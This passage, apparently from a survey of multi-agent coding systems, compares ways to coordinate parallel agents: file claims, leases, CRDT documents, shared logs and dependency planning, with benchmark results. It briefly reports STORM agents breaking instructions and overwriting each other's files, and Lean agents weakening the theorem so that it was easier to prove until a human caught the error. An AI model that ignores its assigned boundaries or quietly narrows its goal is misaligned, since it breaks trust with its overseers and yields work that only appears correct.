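| One agent | 66.4% | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| Worktrees, merged afterwards | 63.8% | 57.4% | 44.0% |
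| STORM | 82.5% | 70.5% | 63.2% |

STORM did better than worktrees with all three models, but better than a single agent only with Claude. However, it beat the single agent with all three models on the share of all tests passed, a measure that gives large libraries more weight. With Claude, the single agent passed 20.7% of all tests and STORM passed 46.2%.

However, the single agent had a smaller budget: it could take 100 steps, while STORM's manager could take 50 and each of its agents 80 per task. The published efficiency figures for Claude imply that the single agent used about $66 and 6.5 hours in total, compared with $292 and 13 hours for STORM. The extra agents completed more of the work on this benchmark but didn't finish sooner. A single agent with four times the budget would have been a fairer comparison.

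Another setup relied only on instructions to keep Claude agents out of each other's files. It scored 65.4%, about 17 points below STORM, and Liu, Chen and colleagues report that agents often broke the rules and overwrote each other's work. This comparison is better evidence for STORM's checks than the one with a single agent, though the explanatory comments may also have contributed to the difference.

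The manager accepted 81% of the changes it reviewed when STORM could use four agents, but 67% when it could use eight. The average score still rose with eight agents, to 87.1%, at a cost of $429. The acceptance rates come from the manager's reviews, so they don't directly measure how often the version check rejected a write.

### Claiming code before writing it

An orchestrator could avoid retries altogether if agents declared what they would change before they started. Nikolaev (2026) tested this in *Claim Plane* on 30 feature pairs from CooperBench, half of which the benchmark labels as conflicting. DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted the changes each feature would need, and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. Nikolaev ran each pair three times under each of four arrangements, for a total of 360 runs.

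| Arrangement | Both features worked | Runs made sequential | Estimated time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Parallel, no claims | 23.3% | 0% | 134 seconds |
| All predicted changes claimed at the start | 50.0% | 96.7% | 188 seconds |
| Only the most certain changes claimed at first | 22.2% | 40.0% | 172 seconds |
| Always sequential | 50.0% | 100% | 181 seconds |

Joint success more than doubled when agents claimed all predicted changes, but only because the claims overlapped in nearly every pair, so the agents worked one after the other. They did so even in 42 of the 45 runs with pairs that the benchmark labels as compatible. With claims, success rose from 6.7% to 60% for conflicting pairs and stayed at 40% for compatible pairs. Always working in sequence gave the same overall success rate without the need to plan claims.

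The narrower claims let more agents work in parallel, but the harness stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to edit code it hadn't claimed. In 45 of those runs, the agent had claimed another part of the same file. The planner could usually predict which files a feature would change, but not which lines. Nikolaev proposes letting agents extend their claims while they work. This version allowed that only for changes already listed as possible.

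Strict claims can also prevent useful work. In *AgentRoom* (2026), coding agents in a shared workspace used a tool to claim files, but the claims were advisory, so other agents could still edit those files. In one test, the agents claimed parts of the project in all six runs and fixed bugs in each other's code in two of them. One of these fixes corrected a routing error in a file that another agent had claimed. A strict claim would have blocked that fix until the owner released the file.

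## Experiments with shared task records and shared documents

A claim shows the other agents that somebody is working on a task. It doesn't show them which tasks are finished or what anyone has learned. Developers often use "shared memory" for all three kinds of information, although each prevents a different kind of repetition:

| Information | Example entry | Repetition it can prevent |
| :- | :- | :- |
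| Who is working on what | Agent A is repairing the date parser | Two agents repair it at the same time |
| What is finished | Agent A has repaired the date parser | Another agent repairs it again later |
| What agents have learned | The parser fails on two-digit years, and a newer library doesn't help | Other agents look for the same fault or try the same library |

A finding may still be useful hours later, but a claim on a task helps only if the other agents read it before they choose their next task. In the CORAL run that Zhang and colleagues traced, one agent successfully built on another's finished version, but no other agent read the note it had written to claim its own task.

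### Leases with and without a record of finished tasks

Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested task claims alone and combined with a record of finished tasks. The test used grite, an open-source coordination system that Sarkar built. Grite keeps the task list as an append-only log of events, such as creating or finishing a task. It stores the log in git's own data instead of in a project file, so agents share it through ordinary fetches and pushes. An agent claims a task by taking an advisory lease, which expires unless the agent renews it, so a crashed agent can't block a task forever.

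Sarkar ran up to 32 agents at once under three conditions. Without coordination, the agents chose tasks freely. With leases only, an agent had to obtain a task's lease before working on it. In the last condition, it also checked whether another agent had already finished the task. With 32 agents, the averages were:

| | No coordination | Leases only | Leases and a record of finished tasks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
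| Share of completions that repeated a finished task | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| Different tasks finished per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |
| Conflicting edits | 410 | 138 | 48 |

Leases alone prevented little duplicated work because a lease ends when the work does:

1. A takes the lease on the date parser and starts to repair it.
2. B asks for the same lease, doesn't get it, and chooses another task.
3. A finishes the repair and releases the lease.
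4. B needs a new task and chooses the date parser again. The lease is free, so B takes it and repeats the repair.

If the agents kept a record of finished tasks, B would find A's entry in step 4 and move on to another task. Carlini's agents also deleted their claim files when they finished, but the other agents could tell from a newly passing test that the work was done.

The table's figures work out to about 10.6 completed tasks a round without coordination and 10.7 with leases, counting repeats. Leases therefore changed the share of tasks that were new but hardly changed the total. The agents completed eight tasks a round with the record and repeated none.

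These agents were scripts, not language models. They picked items from an abstract list and marked them as finished, without reading or writing any code. Sarkar acknowledges this and leaves tests with language models to later work. The 0% result follows almost directly from the scripts' rules, since every script checked the record and skipped finished tasks. A language model may forget to check, or may not recognise its task in an entry that describes the same work differently. The weakness of leases is more likely to apply to language models too, because it appeared even though every script obeyed the leases.

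A blog post with the same main title, *Before the Pull Request* (2026), nevertheless presents the result as a measurement of how much effort parallel agents waste. It puts the figures under the heading "The 78% Waste Problem" and mentions only near the end that the agents were synthetic. The post also suggests that agents record their claims in a file inside the repository. Such a file would work badly with the separate worktrees the post recommends, because an agent couldn't see a new claim until somebody merged it. Grite avoids this problem because all worktrees share its log.

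The experiment had no condition with the shared record alone, so it doesn't establish Sarkar's conclusion that agents need both leases and the record. With only the record, two agents could start the same unfinished task at the same time, but the results don't show how much work that would waste.

### Why leases increased conflicts in another run

In a separate run with more competition for tasks, conflicting edits rose from 104 without coordination to 192 with leases alone, and the number of times an agent redid a finished task rose from 36 to 180. With both leases and the record, there were 12 conflicting edits and no redone tasks.

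Sarkar doesn't explain the reversal, but the way grite counts conflicts suggests a reason. It counts a conflicting edit whenever one agent's entry for a task replaces another's. Leases prevent this when two agents try to update a task at once, but not when one agent redoes a task that another has finished. In the main experiment, leases probably lowered the total by preventing many simultaneous updates. In the high-competition run, agents that couldn't get a lease may have turned to finished tasks, which were always free. The 192 conflicting edits are close to one for each of the 180 redone tasks, which fits this explanation. The counts are also totals, so they would rise if the agents with leases simply completed more work, including repeats.

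### How copies can merge without conflicts

Each agent in grite has its own copy of the log, so two agents may change the same task before they exchange copies. For example, agent A might add the label "urgent" while agent B adds "backend". If a tracker stores each task as one record and keeps only the latest version, one of the labels disappears, which is called a lost update.

grite avoids this with a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. This is a data structure whose copies can change separately and then merge automatically, with every copy reaching the same result. For a set of labels to which agents only add, the merge can keep every label found in either copy. This works because, for any sets x, y and z,

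x ∪ y = y ∪ x, (x ∪ y) ∪ z = x ∪ (y ∪ z), and x ∪ x = x.

The order in which changes arrive therefore makes no difference, and neither does receiving a change twice. Letting agents remove labels takes more bookkeeping.

A task's title is harder to merge because it can have only one value. If two agents change it, grite keeps the later change in every copy and discards the earlier one. In a text document, a CRDT can give every inserted piece of text its own identifier, so if two agents type at the same place, every copy contains both insertions in the same order.

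### CodeCRDT: several agents in one document

Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, had up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents write a program in a shared document of this kind. An agent called the outliner first wrote a skeleton with placeholders for the missing parts. The other agents then claimed the placeholders and filled them in:

1. An agent looks for a placeholder that nobody has claimed.
2. It writes its own name next to the placeholder.
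3. It waits 50 milliseconds for other agents' changes to arrive.
4. It reads the name again. If its own name is still there, it starts work. Otherwise it looks for another placeholder.

When two agents write their names at once, the CRDT eventually keeps one of them in every copy. Pugachev gives a proof that only one agent can win a claim, but it assumes that the copies have converged by the time the agents check. If each agent's change takes 120 milliseconds to reach the other, both agents still see their own names when they check after 50 milliseconds, and both start work. Pugachev reports a median delay of 50 milliseconds, with 5% of updates taking more than 200 milliseconds, but elsewhere gives a synchronisation time of under 10 milliseconds. Carlini's agents didn't rely on a wait to settle claims, because the shared git repository accepted or rejected each push.

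The evaluation had 600 trials. Agents built six small web applications, each 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence.

| Application | Seconds in sequence | Seconds in parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 | 35.9 | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56.1 | 52.2 | −7% | +10% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 | 64.3 | −7% | −12% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 | 76.5 | +36% | +82% |
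| Dashboard | 64.4 | 83.2 | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 | 92.6 | +39% | +189% |

Overall, the parallel runs took 13% longer. The three applications that slowed down were the ones for which parallel agents wrote far more code. Pugachev points out that time per character fell for five of the six applications, and argues that the extra code, not coordination, caused the slowdowns.

Time per character is a poor measure of success because the user asked for a timer, not a certain amount of code. If two agents each wrote the same helper function, time per character would improve. Pugachev suggests that the extra code contains optimisations and safety checks. A language model that graded the programs scored the parallel versions 25% higher for performance but 7.7% lower for code quality, and the overall grade rose by only 1%. Nobody measured how much of the extra code was duplicated.

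The copies converged in every trial, but identical copies can still contain a broken program. Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs and found semantic conflicts such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types. For example, if two agents each declare a variable called `score`, the CRDT keeps both declarations and the program doesn't compile.

The rate is unclear because Pugachev estimates it at 5–10% overall but also gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average less than 20%. The trials also can't show whether a shared document works better than worktrees, because the agents that worked in sequence used the shared document too.

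### Taking away the task list or the shared folder

CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* tests how language-model teams, each with a lead and members, perform with and without a shared task list and a shared folder. The teams succeeded on 31 of 50 pairs of features with both aids, 20 without the task list, and 15 without the folder. A single agent succeeded on 24.

The teams used the folder to exchange code as well as knowledge because they had no shared git server. Without it, a lead would have struggled to combine the two features. The task list showed both claims and finished work, so the test can't show how much each helped.

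Having a record also didn't guarantee that the agents used it well. Across the teams, the number of updates to the task list and the timing of claims predicted merge conflicts hardly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53. This may be partly because both features in a typical benchmark pair require changes to the same files, so agents can claim different tasks and still make conflicting edits.

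### DeLM: a shared queue in place of an orchestrator

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeLM, a system with all three kinds of information and no orchestrator. Agents claim work from a queue that shows whether each item is open, claimed or done, and which agent owns it. The harness also shows which agents are still running, so no agent waits for one that has stopped. A separate log holds short entries about established facts, failed approaches and finished work. Agents can attach files to an entry for others to copy into their own workspaces. Each agent assembles and submits its own complete solution.

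The researchers tested DeLM on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. With GPT-6 Astra, two DeLM agents averaged 85% accuracy in 17 minutes, compared with 72% in 27 minutes for one Codex agent. The two agents cost $13.65 per task, compared with $9.01 for the single agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, two DeLM agents scored 93% in 65 minutes, compared with 82% in 131 minutes for one Claude Code agent, and cost slightly less.

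To find out which parts mattered, they removed one at a time from the two-agent system:

| Version of DeLM | Speed relative to one agent, GPT-6 Astra | Speed relative to one agent, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Complete | 1.54× | 2.02× |
| Owners and agents' status hidden | 0.87× | 0.82× |
| Results shared only after a subtask is finished | 0.98× | 0.93× |
| Direct messages instead of the shared log | 1.09× | 1.03× |

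Hiding who was working on what slowed the agents most. Mao and colleagues found that agents without this information tended to claim overlapping work and noticed the overlap only after both had spent time on it. Each of the three removals eliminated nearly all the speed gain. Their ranking is less certain, because the differences between the reduced versions are small and the experiment used only ten tasks. The accuracy changes are weak evidence, since the largest, 3.3 points, corresponds to about two of the 60 submitted solutions.

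In one run, four agents were designing an optical device, and two of them began adjusting the widths and positions of its ports. One of the two then copied a file from the other and found an entry in which the other had announced the same search. It stopped its own search and went back to improving the material pattern. DeLM's instructions make such discoveries more likely because they require agents to read the log before starting a new subproblem. The example shows how a shared record can end duplicated work early, but Mao and colleagues didn't count how often agents failed to notice it.

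Reading the log accounted for 1.7% to 3.7% of the total cost with Claude and 7.7% to 17.7% with GPT-6 Astra, with the higher figures coming from groups of four. Four agents were faster than two but scored three to four points lower on Terminal-Bench. Mao and colleagues suggest that each agent built less of its solution itself, so a defect in one shared part could spoil several submissions.

DeLM also outperformed the subagents built into Codex and Claude Code. According to Mao and colleagues, those subagents repeated parts of the same investigation because they had no information about each other. The comparison is partly unfair to Claude Code, though. On another ten tasks, from the DeepSWE benchmark, its accuracy fell from 72% to 50% when it used subagents. Most failed runs timed out or submitted no changes, often because the harness had stopped unfinished subagents after ten minutes of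 idle waiting.

### AgentRadio: posting discoveries during the work

*AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on sharing what agents learn. Four Claude Code agents answer a difficult question about a large codebase without changing its files. They first explore the code separately, then agree on how to divide the question. While they work, each posts discoveries and dead ends that might affect the others. A background program shows agents new messages between steps, so they don't have to stop and check for them.

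The researchers used 124 questions and counted an answer as correct only if it contained every required fact. With Claude Opus 4.6, the results were:

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Cost per question |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent | 32.3% | $2.96 |
| One agent, best of six complete runs | 37.9% | $17.76 |
| Four agents with divided work | 39.5% | $5.38 |
| The same, with joint planning and review | 51.6% | $15.59 |
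| The same, with messages during the work | 62.1% | $19.45 |

The only changes in the last step were to when agents could receive messages and what they posted while working. These changes added 10.5 points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0023), and raised the cost by about a quarter. The whole system cost 6.6 times as much as one agent, partly because it was designed to have every agent explore the codebase before they divided the question.

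The best-of-six comparison is weaker than it seems because Ren and colleagues took the best of six complete runs through the benchmark, not the best of six answers to each question. An agent that read all six answers and combined them would have been a stronger baseline for the same budget.

One question concerned MinIO, a storage system, and required evidence from a log that is off by default. When agents could not message each other during the work, one tried to turn the log on, used the wrong setting and gave up without mentioning it. Another found the right setting but never proposed using it. When agents could exchange messages, one turned the log on and posted the results for everyone, and the team's answer included all 16 required facts, compared with 11 without messages. On a question about Grafana, a monitoring program, no agent reached the right conclusion with or without messages,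 so the agents had no correct conclusion to share.

Ren and colleagues measured correct answers, not duplicated work, so their experiment can't show how many repeated searches the messages prevented. Messages may also have distracted agents. Across all questions, the teams with messages found 47 required facts that the teams without messages missed, but missed 23 that those teams found.

### Sharing less than everything

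*Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tested three teams of agents that worked on the same question independently, with a language model choosing the final answer. In some runs, the teams could reuse each other's search results and code from a shared store. With GPT-5.1, storing every step cut the average time on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, from 1,389 to 784 seconds, but accuracy fell from 24.0% to 23.0%. On a second benchmark, GAIA, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 44.2%.

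A small model trained to choose which steps to store raised accuracy to 26.7% and 49.1%, and AssistantBench tasks still took only 882 seconds. It stored 85% of the steps, so the difference came from leaving out the other 15%, or partly from chance. Sharing also makes the three answers less independent. If one team stores a wrong fact and the others reuse it, their agreement is no longer good evidence that the answer is right.

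Agents can also request information only when they need it. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), an agent describes what it is missing, a small model decides whether the request is worth making, and the harness searches the other agents' histories for an answer. Three agents running a Qwen3.5 model completed 62.8% of tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, compared with 53.9% when they couldn't share anything. Sharing this way used 9% more tokens. When every request was approved, the agents completed only 56.7% of tasks and used 13% more tokens.

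The same experiments measured how much the agents' exploration overlapped. If E_i is the set of products or app functions that agent i opened, the difference between two agents is

1 − |E_i ∩ E_j| / |E_i ∪ E_j|,

which is 1 if they opened nothing in common and 0 if they opened exactly the same things. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents that could ask each other overlapped slightly more than independent agents, yet together they looked at more products and used 8% fewer tokens. This is possible because the measure ignores how much the agents explored. Two agents that each open two different products score 1 and cover four products. If each opens six and two are the same, they score 0.8 but cover ten.

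## Experiments with task boundaries and ordering

A shared record often reveals an overlap only after one of the agents has begun the work. An orchestrator can try to prevent the overlap earlier by planning the division before any subagent starts:

1. For each task, list the files it will change and the files it relies on.
2. Give tasks that run at the same time separate files to change.
3. If one task changes something that another relies on, finish and merge the first before starting the second.

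### A plan for four tasks

Suppose that a booking system needs these changes:

| Task | Working time | Changes | Relies on |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A: introduce a new date format | 5 minutes | `dates.py` | nothing else |
| B: store bookings in that format | 20 minutes | `server.py` | `dates.py` |
| C: show bookings in a calendar | 25 minutes | `page.py` | `dates.py` |
| D: limit customers to five bookings | 10 minutes | `server.py` | nothing else |

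B and C need the new format, so A comes before both. B and D change the same file and can't run together. Either could go first, but B has to wait for A anyway, so the planner starts with D. In the resulting dependency graph, each arrow points to the task that has to wait:

```
A → C
A → B
D → B
```

A and D start together. C starts when A finishes at minute 5, and B starts when D finishes at minute 10. B and C both end at minute 30, whereas one agent would need 60 minutes. B and C must start from a version that contains A's change, so their worktrees can't be created at the beginning.

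There is never work for more than two agents here. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a study of agents that operate programs through their graphical interfaces, likewise found that dependencies mostly determine how much work can run in parallel. The degree of parallelism was about 2.2 on tasks that could be divided and close to 1 on serial tasks.

The planner also has to decide which agent gets which tasks. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, score a division P of the work by

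T(P) = W(P) + α · C(P).

W is the time taken by the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, including tasks that wait because their agent is busy. C is the overhead of passing information between agents whose tasks depend on each other, and α is the weight given to it. Suppose each arrow between two agents adds two minutes to C and α is 1. One agent doing everything scores 60. If one agent does tasks A and C and another does D and B, only the arrow from A to B crosses between them, and the score is 30 + 2 = 32. With four agents, all three arrows cross, and the score is 30 + 6 = 36, because the two extra agents add communication without reducing W.

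Yang, Nie and colleagues built a system called Co-Coder around this formula. A model drafts a list of files, functions and imports from a project's requirements, and Co-Coder then gives closely connected files to the same agent. On ten small Python projects, its code passed 68.1% of the tests, compared with 56.8% for a sequential version, and it worked 1.81 times as fast at 28% lower cost. On 18 larger projects, it was 2.10 times as fast and 35% cheaper. Parallel agents that divided those larger projects by file were 1.56 times as fast as the sequential version but cost 60% more, so the way files are grouped seems to matter. The agents wrote these projects from scratch, so the planner could choose the boundaries between files, which it would have to discover in an existing program.

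### Warnings compared with plans

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tests whether planning works better than warning agents about each other's edits. Its benchmark, NP-Bench, compares agents that get no coordination, agents that get a warning once the system has seen a relevant edit, and agents that get a plan with assigned files and a merge order before they start. After each run, the benchmark merges the branches with git and tests the result. The planner is part of Nerveplane, Muku's own coordination program.

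| | No coordination | Warning after an edit | Plan in advance |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Scripted scenarios that merged and worked | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Merge conflicts in those scenarios | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Live runs with Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Live runs with GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Live runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

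The plan did better than the warning only when agents worked at the same time and had made their edits before the warning arrived. When one task followed another, the warning arrived in time and worked as well as the plan. When the tasks were unrelated, all three arrangements succeeded. The agents were scripts that always obeyed a plan or a timely warning, so the nine successes confirm the planner's logic but don't predict how language models will behave.

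In the live runs, one agent replaced an invoice field called `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, in whole cents. The other agent had to write a function to add up invoices, starting from a version of the code that still had the old field. The branches merged cleanly, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field.

The comparison favours the plan because it described the new field and instructed the second agent to use it, while the warning said only that a teammate might be editing something. Muku acknowledges that this doesn't separate the effects of timing and precision, and he didn't test a late but precise warning. In the STALE experiments, a precise description of a finished change was enough for most agents to succeed, so the plan's content may explain much of the difference.

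Muku also checked whether agents respected their boundaries. In five runs with Opus, none of the agents edited the file it was told to leave alone. Agents in the STORM test often broke similar rules, but they were working on whole libraries, for much longer, and had more reason to break them.

Muku expected agents to answer more accurately if Nerveplane sent them the one fact they needed instead of leaving it in a long context. Sending only that fact greatly reduced the number of tokens, but it made no difference to accuracy when the full context fitted in the model's window.

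### A manager with isolated workers

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, combine planning with worktrees. In their system, CAID, a manager directs several agents called engineers:

1. The manager builds a dependency graph and commits any setup the engineers will share, so they all start from the same version.
2. It assigns tasks whose prerequisites are already on the main branch. Files that depend heavily on each other go to one engineer.
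3. Each engineer works in its own worktree, tests its changes and commits them.
4. The manager merges the commit. If there is a conflict, the engineer who submitted it fetches the latest version and resolves it.
5. The manager updates the graph and assigns the next task.

Engineers also have instructions not to commit changes to certain shared files, such as the one that initialises a Python package.

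Geng and Neubig tested CAID by having agents write the function bodies of 16 Python libraries, as in the STORM test, and reproduce the methods of 20 research papers in code. CAID used four engineers for the libraries and two for the papers. The table shows average scores as percentages.

| Model | Libraries, one agent | Libraries, CAID | Papers, one agent | Papers, CAID |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
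| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 57.2 | 63.3 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 10.5 | 36.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 45.4 |

CAID scored higher than the single agent in all six comparisons, though GLM's gain on the libraries could be due to chance (p = 0.095). MiniMax's gain on the papers was large partly because the single agent scored zero on 13 of the 20.

The extra agents didn't save time. With Claude, CAID took an average of 26 minutes and about $8 per library, compared with 12 minutes and $2 for one agent. CAID's agents could also take more steps in total. Geng and Neubig doubled the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 and found little or no improvement. But with Claude, the single agent had used an average of only 67 of its 100 steps on the papers, so it often stopped for a reason other than the limit. A stronger comparison would have made the single agent check and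 continue its work.

They also tested CAID without isolation. The manager still assigned separate files and warned the engineers not to interfere with each other, but everyone worked in one folder. The results with Claude were:

| | One agent | Manager, shared folder | Manager, worktrees |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Libraries | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| Papers | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

Worktrees helped most on the papers, where the manager had no existing file structure to guide the division. On the papers, a team sharing one folder did slightly worse than a single agent. The smaller benefit of worktrees on the libraries is less certain. In the STORM test, which used a newer Claude model, agents that relied on instructions did slightly better than agents with worktrees.

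No version of CAID kept the worktrees but removed the planning, so the closest evidence comes from runs in which the manager planned well or badly. On the minitorch library, one CAID run passed 34.3% of the tests, while another passed 8.7%, about half of what a single agent achieved. In the better run, the manager assigned `autodiff.py`, a file that many tests depend on, but in the worse run none of the several busy engineers had that file.

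On another library, simpy, four engineers with separate files reached 92.1%. With eight, the manager assigned different functions in `events.py` to several engineers, and the result fell to 44.3%. Across all the libraries, the average rose when Geng and Neubig went from two engineers to four and fell when they went to eight. The simpy runs suggest this may be partly because a manager that runs out of separate files starts dividing single ones. But these are individual runs, so part of each difference may be luck.

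### An orchestrator that chose separate files

In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used agents to translate a theorem about quantum states into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The resulting library has 705 files and about 227,000 lines, and running the models cost $20,206.

The orchestrator usually started three to five subagents at once and gave each its own set of files to edit. When they finished, it merged their changes and built the whole library. Lu and colleagues report that they neither enforced this pattern nor hinted at it.

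This is only partly true. In their published prompt, they tell the orchestrator to break large goals into lemmas that agents can prove in parallel, plan the order of dependencies, and delegate independent lemmas at the same time. The prompt doesn't mention giving agents separate files, so that does seem to have been the orchestrator's own choice. Later sessions could also read notes from earlier ones, including notes on coordination, so they may have picked up the habit there instead of rediscovering it.

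The division was a convention that subagents could break, and Lu and colleagues don't count how often they did. Such a division is unusually safe in Lean because the final build checks whether each proof still fits the statements it uses.

Even so, a mistaken assumption can pass every check. Early in the project, the agents added a condition that made the theorem easier to prove but limited it to a narrow class of cases. Many later lemmas relied on this condition. Everything compiled, and using separate files did not help, because the error was in the statement that the agents were all trying to prove. A human reviewer had to point it out, and the agents then reorganised many of the earlier arguments.

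The orchestrator also reduced repeated searching. It often sent an inexpensive agent to search Lean's mathematical library for useful results, then gave that agent's memo to the agent writing the proof.

### Dividing a research question before or after the first findings

A research orchestrator may not know what the second task is until the first has produced an answer. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a planner leave a dependent task undivided until its prerequisites are finished.

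One question required the agents to identify an author of a 1993 role-playing-game supplement who had also written a children's book in 2015. They then had to trace his father's radio programme to a station and find the year it first broadcast. Once the planner had the names of the supplement's four authors, it created a task to check which of them had written the children's book. A version that divided the whole question at the start didn't have those names when it planned, so it ran a separate search for children's authors who had worked on role-playing games, then another task to compare the two lists. Both versions found the right year, 1980, but the first used four tasks and the second used five.

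Deng and colleagues compared the two versions on 200 questions from BrowseComp, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| | Divided at the start | Divided as findings arrived |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Correct answers | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Median worker runs per question | 16 | 14 |
| Median time | 30.0 minutes | 25.2 minutes |
| Questions on which the planner started over | 22.5% | 17.5% |

The accuracy difference is three questions, which could easily be chance. The savings in time and worker runs are consistent with the example but also modest. One reason the differences are small is that only 57 of the 200 questions led the normal system to divide a task after its prerequisites had finished. On the rest, there was little to make the two versions behave differently.

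Both versions could also discard a failing plan and make a new one from the evidence collected so far, which may have corrected some bad early divisions of the task. When Deng and colleagues removed this ability from the normal system, accuracy fell to 89.5%, with five fewer questions answered correctly.

### Guidance for users of coding products

Anthropic recommends starting an agent team in Claude Code with three to five members and giving each five or six tasks. For 15 independent tasks, it suggests three members. It advises using a single session or ordinary subagents instead of a team when tasks must be done in order, edit the same file or have many dependencies. Team members can't create teams of their own.

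Claude Code doesn't let an agent claim a task in the shared list until the tasks it depends on are complete, and it uses a file lock to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Agents sometimes fail to mark a task as finished, which blocks every task that depends on it.

File ownership, by contrast, is only advice. Cognition's Devin runs parallel workers on separate virtual machines, so giving them separate files helps avoid merge conflicts rather than lost updates. Anthropic gives no measurements for its recommended team size, although CAID did best with four engineers on the libraries and gained little from more than two on the papers.

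### When a task turns out to need more files

A plan depends on an accurate list of what each task will touch. Muku uses handwritten lists and leaves predicting them to later work. CAID's libraries came with their files and empty functions already in place. A user who reports a bug usually can't say which files the repair will change, and the agent may find out only halfway through the repair.

Accurate lists of changed files don't prevent all conflicts, because agents can still read outdated information or start from different versions of the code. Dividing a single file or document among agents doesn't solve the problem either. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, the hardest tasks required agents to make separate edits to one shared document.

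In Claim Plane, Nikolaev tried to deal with uncertain task boundaries by having the planner list the changes a task will certainly need separately from those it may need. An agent starts with permission for only the certain changes. When it first tries to make a possible change, the harness checks for conflicts with other agents' current claims and, if there are none, grants permission for that file or part of a file. The harness blocks changes that are on neither list.

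In the booking example, the agent on task D might find that the page needs an error message for customers who reach the limit. If the planner had listed `page.py` as a possible change, the agent could get permission to edit it at minute 4, before C starts, and C would have to wait. If the agent asked at minute 8, the harness would refuse because C would already have claimed the file. Claiming `page.py` for D from the start would avoid the refusal, but it would delay C by five minutes even if D never needed the file.

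Before the larger test, Nikolaev tried this on six pairs of features from CooperBench, with one run per arrangement:

| Arrangement | Both features worked | Pairs made sequential at the start |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Parallel, no claims | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Certain and possible changes claimed at the start | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Possible changes claimed when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| Always sequential | 4 of 6 | 6 |

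The harness granted all seven requests for possible changes, but it stopped two runs because an agent tried to make a change the planner hadn't listed. The second and fourth arrangements both ran every pair in sequence and still differed by two successes, so differences of this size mean little. In the larger test, claiming possible changes only when needed did no better than making no claims.

CAID and HTN-Orchestrate can revise their plans, but mainly between tasks. CAID's manager updates its graph after an engineer submits work, and the HTN-Orchestrate planner waits for a group of tasks to finish, or stops the group, before revising its plan. If an engineer in CAID needs a colleague's file halfway through a task, the manager normally gets this information only when the engineer commits. By then, both engineers may have changed the file.
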